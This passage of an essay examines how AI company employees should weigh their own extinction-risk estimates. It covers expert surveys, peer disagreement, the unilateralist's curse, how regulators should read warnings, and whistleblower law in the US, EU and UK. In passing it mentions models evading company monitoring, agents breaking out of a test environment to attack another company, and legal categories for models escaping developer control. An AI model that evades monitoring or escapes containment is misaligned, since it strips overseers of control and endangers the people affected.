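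Coxon may have heard this view from others. After he resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which drew on interviews with a dozen employees, describes researchers at several companies discussing the danger in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. These conversations are a sensible way to share evidence, but they also mean people can adopt a view because their friends hold it. An outsider who hears the same estimate from ten employees doesn't know how many of them reached it independently.

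Other pressures make employees less likely to believe that their work is dangerous. Many own part of the company, and Kokotajlo's stake was most of his family's net worth. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, so its staff can see what bad news costs them. Few people want to conclude that their friends at work are endangering everyone. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

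Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Safety researchers like him have some incentive to think the danger is real, since otherwise their jobs are pointless, and some incentive to think it is manageable, since otherwise they ought to quit. Nobody has measured these biases, so we can't assume they cancel out, or correct an employee's 10 per cent estimate by subtracting a few points for selection and adding a few for equity.

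### What other experts estimate

Surveys of people who understand AI but mostly don't work at frontier developers can help show whether employees' views are unusual. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

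The survey's respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 respondents, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

About 760 published AI researchers, 51 per cent of the 1,489 who answered, put the risk at one in ten or higher. They may not represent the field, because nine in ten of those invited didn't respond, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer or too busy to. People at frontier developers were probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to. But whatever the others think, hundreds of researchers hold this view, so an employee who shares it is expressing a fairly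 ordinary opinion for the profession. She could have reached it without access to secrets.

The figures are still weak evidence about the risk itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent on this question in the previous survey. The median therefore doubled in a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The researchers' answers about timing are harder to excuse. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but a 50 per cent chance that every occupation would be automatable only by 2098. These answers are 56 years apart, although both questions are about machines that can do all human work.

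The concerns researchers report also depend on how the question is asked. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about something else. There is little newer data. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. With so few respondents, the poll mainly shows that researchers still disagreed.

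The Forecasting Research Institute got lower numbers with a more precise question. In May and June 2026 it asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progresses slowly, the median expert gave this a chance of 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, which the survey described as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert's figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

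In an earlier study, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to make forecasts and spend months debating them and trying to change one another's minds. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

| Whose estimate | Of what | By when | Probability |
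|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Balesni, then at OpenAI | AI kills all humans | No date | Over 10% |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Median AI researcher, AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
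| Median expert, 2026 panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Median expert, 2026 panel, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

The repeated 10 per cent does not show agreement, because the estimates refer to different outcomes. AI Impacts counts a future in which everyone lives comfortably under the permanent control of machines, but the 2026 panel does not. The panel does count a disaster that kills a billion people and from which civilisation recovers, which AI Impacts leaves out. Hubinger gives a higher probability than the median expert does for 2050 in the rapid scenario, even though Hubinger's estimate is for a much worse outcome and covers less than half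 the time.

Inside an AI company, a 10 per cent estimate of existential risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), so in some cases it may hardly be a calculation. Chatbots seem to give the same figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Since such models learn from human writing, their answer is not an independent check on what humans believe.

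An employee may have good evidence about which of the panel's two scenarios is happening. If she has watched an unreleased model match the best people in field after field, she can reasonably put more weight on rapid progress, and the median expert's own figure for 2100 then rises from 2 per cent towards 10. To go much higher, she has to disagree with the median expert about what will happen once such systems exist. The panel's written comments suggest that much of this disagreement is about politics. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity, and she can't judge whether they are right from what she has seen of an unreleased model.

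### What disagreement permits

Experts who have studied the question for years still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. Philosophers have discussed what a person should believe when an epistemic peer, someone equally capable with the same evidence, disagrees with them. In an example from David Christensen, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, since neither has independent reason to think the other made the mistake. Thomas Kelly replies that this ignores the arithmetic. If one friend added up correctly, the bill supports her answer, and she may be entitled to stay closer to it.

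The engineer can say that outside forecasters aren't her peers, because she has evidence they lack. This is a good reply on how capable the models are, but a poor one on how governments will behave, which the forecasters may have a better record of predicting. It doesn't work against a colleague on the same team who has seen the same tests and isn't worried.

Forecasters' track records give an employee little help in deciding whom to trust. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-run questions and found no clear relation between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought extinction was. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to take fast progress more seriously than the superforecasters did in 2022, but it doesn't show that the people who feared extinction forecast more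 accurately.

Longer discussion hasn't settled the disagreement either. In a later project by the institute, people worried about AI and sceptics spent weeks examining each other's arguments. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. Adam Elga has argued that people in disputes like this rarely regard each other as peers, because they disagree about so many connected questions that each side's own views give it reason to doubt the other's judgement.

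Suppose the engineer accepts Christensen's advice and meets a sceptical colleague halfway. She puts the risk of human extinction at 10 per cent and he puts it at 0.1 per cent. The simple average is about 5 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, is about 1 to 95, or roughly 1 per cent. There is no agreed way to choose between the two methods, and the results differ by a factor of five. But even 1 per cent is far more than a regulator should ignore. The disagreement should make her less sure of her number and her colleague less sure that there is nothing to worry about.

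High estimates need more support. Suppose that the engineer began with the median researcher's 10 per cent and now, after two years at the company, says 50. Her odds have risen from 1:9 to 1:1. To justify that change, what she learned must be nine times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. A failed safety test is much weaker evidence than that, because a company that eventually makes its models safe will also see plenty of failed tests. It would be stronger evidence if every known method of control had failed on each new generation of models and nobody had a replacement. She may reasonably believe the 50 per cent figure herself, but she can't expect anyone else to act on it without hearing what changed her mind.

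### The engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot system, was sentient. Google had asked him to test whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. In long conversations, it produced statements that it had feelings and was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine raised the matter with his managers and, when they dismissed it, published an edited transcript. Google said that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence didn't support them. The company put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and fired him in July. Most AI researchers who commented thought he was wrong.

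Lemoine had used the system far more than his critics had, but that didn't help him judge whether it was sentient. Developers train such systems on vast amounts of human writing, in which people often describe their feelings and fears, so a chatbot would produce much the same sentences whether it was sentient or not. The transcript was therefore weak evidence either way, and more of it would have been no better. Google had no hidden test result that could have settled the question either, since scientists have no agreed test for sentience.

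An employee who fears extinction should ask whether she would have seen the same thing if she were wrong. His transcript failed that test, and an eloquent conversation with a model about wiping out humanity fails it for the same reason. An incident in which agents break out of a test environment and attack another company is better evidence. It shows that the developer could not contain that system on that day, although it takes several further steps to get from there to extinction.

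Hundreds of AI researchers share her fear, whereas hardly any experts shared Lemoine's conclusion. A company that dismisses her as another Lemoine is also dismissing those researchers. But in both cases, evidence from inside the company is least useful for judging the most dramatic part of the claim.

### Where employees know more than anyone else

The same access is much more useful for claims about how a company behaves. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, so he saw the work of many teams. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that the companies building this technology weren't being nearly careful enough. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes him as not even that worried about existential risk. Readers can take his criticism of the company's safety culture seriously whatever they think about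 the risk of extinction.

In Fortune (2026), the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz criticized Coxon for offering no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon hadn't blown the whistle on either company, because he revealed no non-public information about their practices. Other insiders have been more concrete. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists, and described those concerns as, if anything, more operationally specific than earlier ones from named whistleblowers.

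Employees can also be wrong about conduct. Someone who finds an internal model running without the promised safeguards may not know that another team approved an exception last week, or that the safeguards are on a different server. Kokotajlo may have been wrong about the Indian test of Bing. As in that case, the company's records can usually show whether the employee was right.

So the engineer has a good reason to break her one-in-ten estimate into separate claims before she takes it to anyone. She may be able to state as fact that the last three models evaded the company's monitoring, that the safety framework required a fix before further training, and that training went ahead without one. An investigator can check each of these claims without sharing her belief that the third model from now could kill everyone.

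## What goes wrong when each employee decides alone?

The engineer is rarely the only person who could disclose what she knows. If the last three models evaded the company's monitoring, her whole team has probably seen the results, along with a few managers and security staff. Most of them may think publishing the results would do more harm than good, but any one of them who disagrees can still publish them.

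### One mistaken person is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on her own judgement of whether the step would serve the common good. Whoever takes the step is likely to be overrating its value. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) opens with a similar problem in auctions. The winner may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less.

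Suppose that publishing the results would be harmful, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each person who has the results estimates that value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. That takes an error of more than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If five people decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent. With 25 people it is 99 per cent. If the five voted instead, a majority would favour publishing only 3 per cent of the time.

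Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. The average of many such estimates would be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest one, which tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

Bostrom and colleagues offer Joseph Rotblat as a possible real example. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. Other scientists were able to make the same discovery, and some may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Saunders admires Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project, and Rotblat seems to have acted conscientiously both then and when he confided in colleagues.

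### Talking, discounting and deferring

The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should lower their chance of acting alone by enough to cancel the curse. It discusses several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the engineer to talk to colleagues who have already seen the results. She may learn that one of them found a bug in the test. But if she shows the results to ten more people, each of them could publish the results too. Colleagues may also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

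She can also discount her own estimate. An experienced bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth, because winning would mean that hers was probably the highest estimate. The engineer should likewise ask what she would believe if everyone else with the same facts had decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this discount for a case where the true values of possible disclosures also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people are in this position, each should act only if the perceived value is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do such a calculation in practice, and it requires a guess at how many others are in the same position.

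An employee can also keep her opinion and let someone else decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest of the five decide would cut the chance of a harmful disclosure from 58 to 16 per cent, because only one person's error would matter. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and customs or to hold a majority vote. An employee who can't safely ask her colleagues can instead imagine how they would vote.

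People who think a project is harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, as Bostrom and colleagues note, so a vote among those with the means excludes them. Likewise, many people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build have refused to work for the companies or have resigned. An engineer who defers to most of her colleagues is deferring to a group that her employer selected. The bias may run the other way on a safety team, which people who fear AI are more likely to join. Neither group can speak for the billions of people whose lives are at stake.

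### Fear pushes the other way

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with the clearance to read them presumably opposed a leak, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own principle, and concede that it is far from clear whether the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that concession.

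They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have sided with Ellsberg. They also suggest that other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act alone, in which case the curse would have helped by offsetting those pressures.

Employees are under this kind of pressure because they can lose their jobs. Suppose disclosure has a true value of +1, but each of the five employees is so afraid of dismissal that she discloses only when she perceives its value to be above +2. She again needs an error of more than +1, so she discloses 16 per cent of the time. Because any one of the five can disclose alone, the chance that somebody does is 58 per cent. If a majority had to be willing, the chance would be 3 per cent.

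The same assumptions give the following results for other ways in which five people might decide.

| How the five decide | Chance of disclosure if it is harmful (−1) | Chance of disclosure if it is good (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks it good discloses | 58% | Over 99% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| They hold a secret majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone discloses, but only above a perceived value of 1 | 11% | 97% |
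| Anyone discloses, but fear raises the bar to 2 | Under 1% | 58% |
| A majority must disclose openly, and fear raises the bar to 2 | Almost 0% | 3% |

A secret vote does well in both columns if fear doesn't affect how people vote. Fear prevents almost all the harmful disclosures, but also 42 per cent of the good ones. If employees are already this frightened, advice to be wary of acting alone will mostly stop disclosures that should have happened. How often employees expect companies to punish people matters more here than how often companies actually do.

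No one knows how sure real employees need to be before they disclose, so we can't use the model to determine whether the engineer is too cautious or not cautious enough. The curse is worst for steps that nobody can reverse, so she has another reason to be most careful about those. She should want several colleagues to agree before she publishes the details of a dangerous capability, but she shouldn't have to wait for a majority before telling a regulator about a skipped test.

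### Companies have the same problem

The objection to one employee deciding for everyone also applies to a company that decides alone whether to build a system. Suppose building a system would be harmful, again with a value of −1, and five companies each judge for themselves whether to build it. If each makes the same kind of error as before, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them builds it.

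The real figure may well be higher because the prospect of profit makes companies more eager to act, unlike fear of dismissal, which makes employees more reluctant. If each company builds whenever it perceives the value to be above −1, it builds half the time, and the chance that at least one of the five builds is 97 per cent.

Executives can reply that a careful company might build the system more safely than a careless one, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. In Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), Jacob Coxon says that people at Anthropic reasoned this way, believing that no one else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". But several companies can each believe that they are the most careful, and at most one of them is right.

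If the companies agreed to slow down, any one could ruin the agreement by not slowing down. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same problem in reverse, since the company that values the agreement least decides whether it survives. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that executives also feared such an agreement might break antitrust law. A company can still pause by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

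### How far a warning should move an outsider

An outsider who hears a warning has to decide how much to believe it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has a serious safety problem, which is odds of 1 to 9. An employee then warns her that it does. If such a warning is six times as likely when the problem is real as when it isn't, the odds become 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. If a second employee, who has seen different evidence and hasn't spoken to the first, gives the same warning, the odds become 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. But if the second employee is only repeating the first, he would have given the warning whether or not the problem was real, so her estimate should stay at 40 per cent.

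These figures apply when a regulator picks an employee and asks. Usually the employee comes forward unasked, and the regulator then has to consider how many others could have done so. Suppose 50 people could warn her, each with a probability of 12 per cent if the problem were real and 2 per cent if it weren't. Each person is still six times as likely to warn her if the problem is real. But even if nothing were wrong, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 would warn her. If she knows only that somebody complained, she should raise her estimate that the problem is real from 10 per cent to about 15.

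She can learn more by questioning other members of the team separately, before they have discussed it with each other. If they say nothing, she can't tell whether they see no problem or are afraid to speak. A document helps her more, because she can read it herself without asking how many people agree with the person who brought it.

A warning is also weaker evidence if the person would give it anyway for commercial reasons. If the likelihood ratio falls from six to two, the regulator's probability rises from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent. People have often dismissed such warnings from tech leaders as marketing, or as a way to get regulation that benefits the biggest companies (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). These suspicions are more plausible about a chief executive than about a researcher who resigns.

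### A thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier. They did not ask for a pause. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

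The thousand signatures are probably not independent warnings, so the regulator would be wrong to multiply its odds by six for each one. They came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which Metz and Ghaffary mention in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, so many signatories were probably reacting to the same event. Many also talk to one another. According to The Irish Times, some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. The list of names that a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied on the first day includes Nanda, Phuong, Hubinger, Williams and Coxon, so treating the July letter and their September statements as separate warnings counts these people twice.

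The signatories also meant different things by signing. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race that humanity had to coordinate to survive, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this range of views was partly by design. His *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* praised the wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. That wording probably attracted more signatures, but outsiders can learn less from each one.

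Mowshowitz also quotes Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The other 96 per cent of the combined workforce may have disagreed, been nervous, or not yet seen the letter. Nobody can sign against a petition, so the signatures don't show how many staff oppose it. In the model above, 16 per cent of people wrongly favour a harmful step, so a company with 5,000 staff could produce nearly 800 sincere signatures for a proposal that most of its staff rightly opposed.

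Signing also carried little risk for many people. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported it. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, so some evidently thought signing could hurt them.

The letter is much better evidence about the progress of automated research than about extinction. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and they are in a good position to know whether their companies are close to automating AI research.

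The letter may have been more useful to the employees themselves. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different companies, and in China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. An employee who imagines how her colleagues would vote can now guess the result a little better. Nobody had to break a confidence to sign, and no single signatory's mistake could decide the outcome.

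Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a more permanent group on social media that September, two days after Coxon resigned. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aimed to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

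Members of such a coalition can check a company's commitments without agreeing about extinction. An employee could also ask them whether her worry sounded reasonable before she did anything drastic. But people who join are already concerned, so she would need to ask a few sceptics too. If she showed a confidential test result to members from rival companies to get their advice, she would already have disclosed it outside her company, and any of them could pass it on.

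## What must an employee believe to be protected by law?

If the company fires the engineer for taking her concern to her manager or a government agency, she may be able to win compensation or get her job back, depending on which statute covers her. Statutes differ on what a warning may be about, how well founded it must be and who may receive it. Almost all protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, but far fewer protect one whose employer has broken no law.

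### Why the law protects honest mistakes

Much of the case law on this comes from the US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects federal government employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other things. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), a civilian employee of the Air Force had criticised its new standards for college courses on its bases. A federal appeals court held that he needed more than a sincere belief. A disinterested observer with the essential facts that he knew or could readily have found out had to be able to reasonably conclude that the government was guilty of gross mismanagement. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 2012.

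The observer has the employee's inside information, so a court can't dismiss the engineer's belief just because it would surprise outsiders. But the observer also knows any facts the engineer could easily have checked. If a colleague had already reported a bug in the safety test, in a channel she reads every day, her alarm at the result would probably not count as reasonable. She doesn't have to show that every sensible person would agree with her, only that the observer could reasonably reach her conclusion.

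The court added that an employee's purely subjective view is not enough, even if other employees share it. By that standard, the 1,324 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* would not be enough to make a signatory's fears reasonable. Evidence of what independent experts think should count for more. About half of the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher, so an observer could hardly call the general fear unreasonable. But the survey was about AI as a whole, so the engineer would still need evidence about her own company's models.

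There is a good reason to protect employees who are mistaken. In the example in the previous section, one employee's warning raised a regulator's estimate of the chance that a company had a serious safety problem from 10 to 40 per cent. The warning was more likely to be wrong than right, but the regulator would still want to hear it. If the law protected only true warnings, that employee would have a 60 per cent chance of being unprotected, and most people in her position would keep quiet.

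A false accusation also does an innocent company little harm if a regulator reads its records in confidence and finds nothing wrong, but much more if a newspaper prints the accusation. This helps explain why many statutes protect reports to managers and officials but not to journalists.

### When is a danger "substantial and specific"?

Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway with reduced patrols. Her superiors suspended and later fired her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the same appeals court listed three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and what its consequences would be. In 2010, the court held that her statements about the parkway met the standard, and she got her job back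 in 2011.

A disclosure about extinction risk is weak on likelihood. The court wrote that disclosing a danger should not be protected if the danger could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions." The engineer estimates the chance of extinction at one in ten, which a government lawyer could call improbable. The engineer could reply that people call a one in ten chance of a fatal accident dangerous, not speculative. But her estimate depends on several things that haven't happened yet, such as the company training a much more capable model and its controls failing, and a court may well find each of them speculative.

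Timing also weakens the engineer's case. The court considered a harm likely in the immediate or near future much more specific than one likely in the distant future, and she fears models that nobody has built. Her case would be stronger if the training run that worried her were due to start next week.

In *Chambers*, the court treated a danger's likelihood and timing as bearing on whether it is *specific*, and its consequences as bearing on whether it is *substantial*. A danger must be both, so even extinction, the worst possible consequence, may not qualify if it is remote enough. Courts don't multiply the probability of a harm by its size. If they did, a one in ten chance of killing 8 billion people would count as 800 million expected deaths, far more than the danger on the parkway in *Chambers*.

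*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that courts do not require a catastrophe, and a warning about road accidents was enough to protect Chambers. The engineer may therefore be better protected if she warns of a smaller harm. A report that the current model has evaded monitoring three times and could attack a hospital's network this month is more specific than one about human extinction, even though extinction is her real worry.

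None of this applies directly to her, since she doesn't work for the government. But the phrase "substantial and specific danger" also appears in several state laws and in the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers, and judges interpreting it there will probably look to *Chambers*.

### What existing American law covers

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry. For example, it covered nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, and airlines later. Railway workers can report "hazardous safety or security conditions", as Bullock and Arnold note, but there is no equivalent for AI.

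Two federal laws may still help some employees of AI companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover staff of listed companies whose disclosures concern securities fraud or a violation of the securities regulator's rules. An Anthropic employee could use it if she reasonably believed that the company had misled shareholders about its safety tests, but not if her only concern was extinction. Another law covers employees of federal contractors, including for disclosures about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier developers sell to the government, but its text doesn't make clear whether the danger has to be connected with the contract, so relying on this law would be risky for an employee.

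Most employees of the leading American AI developers work in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects them if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information they disclose shows a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The section covers every industry and job, but it doesn't protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

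SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, narrows the gap partly by giving developers new legal duties. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Breaching either duty violates state law, so section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports a breach, whatever their job. The company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, which misrepresented the results of its cyberattack test, would now be breaking California law if the attacks were severe enough to count as catastrophic.

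SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. (The law also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal process.)

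The definition of catastrophic risk varies between accounts because the bill changed. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the think tank LawAI, describes a draft with a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The enacted law lowers this to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. LawAI's example of a risk outside the draft's list is a model that is very good at planning terrorist attacks with conventional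 explosives, and the enacted list doesn't cover it either.

Extinction caused by a model that escaped control would easily meet the threshold. The engineer's job is a bigger obstacle, because this part of SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but someone who designs training runs may not, even if she knows more about the danger than anyone on the safety team.

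Illinois has a more generous rule. Its statute protects employees in any industry who have a "good faith belief" that one of their employer's activities poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Until 2025 the law required reasonable cause, whereas good faith mainly requires that the employee honestly hold the belief. For example, an employee who read an eloquent threat from a chatbot and became convinced that it would destroy humanity might well believe this in good faith, although a disinterested observer would not. This leniency is acceptable because the statute protects disclosures to officials, courts and superiors, who can read a bad report and put it aside. The statute's main limitation for AI is that few people train frontier models in Illinois.

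According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. Illinois is also an exception. New York's Labor Law protects an employee who reports an activity that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. It generally requires her to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body.

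### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who, when they made their report, had reasonable grounds to believe that it was true and fell within the directive's scope. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report infringements of that act. The directive covers actual and potential breaches of EU law, as well as acts that technically comply with the rules but defeat their object or purpose, but it doesn't cover a danger that involves neither.

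The AI Act, however, makes some dangers a legal matter. A company that provides one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which can include loss of control. If the engineer's employer never assessed that risk, she has a breach to report. If it assessed the risk properly and estimated 0.1 per cent where she estimated 10, she probably has only a disagreement, though she could argue that such a low estimate defeats the purpose of the rules. The act mostly covers models on the EU market, so a model the company keeps for its own use may fall outside it.

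The directive goes further than most American laws in protecting people who speak to the press. An employee may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a "risk of irreversible damage". Extinction would be irreversible, but she can use this provision only if there is a breach.

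British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, can protect a disclosure even if no law has been broken. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penta*, a case about a breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. If that reading also applies to health and safety, an employee who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten seems to fail the test by her own estimate.

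I think she has the better argument, because the act is about people being *endangered* rather than harmed. Someone who makes you play Russian roulette has endangered you, even though you will probably survive.

 A court could accept this and still find her estimate unreasonable.

She would also have to disclose information with enough factual content to show the danger, so a bare statement that the risk is 10 per cent would not qualify. The conditions for protection are stricter if she tells the press rather than her employer. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter before or have a good reason for not doing so, but the act does not require this when the failure is exceptionally serious.

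### The bill before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties, would give AI workers a single federal protection. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a suitable person inside the company, but the bill doesn't mention the press.

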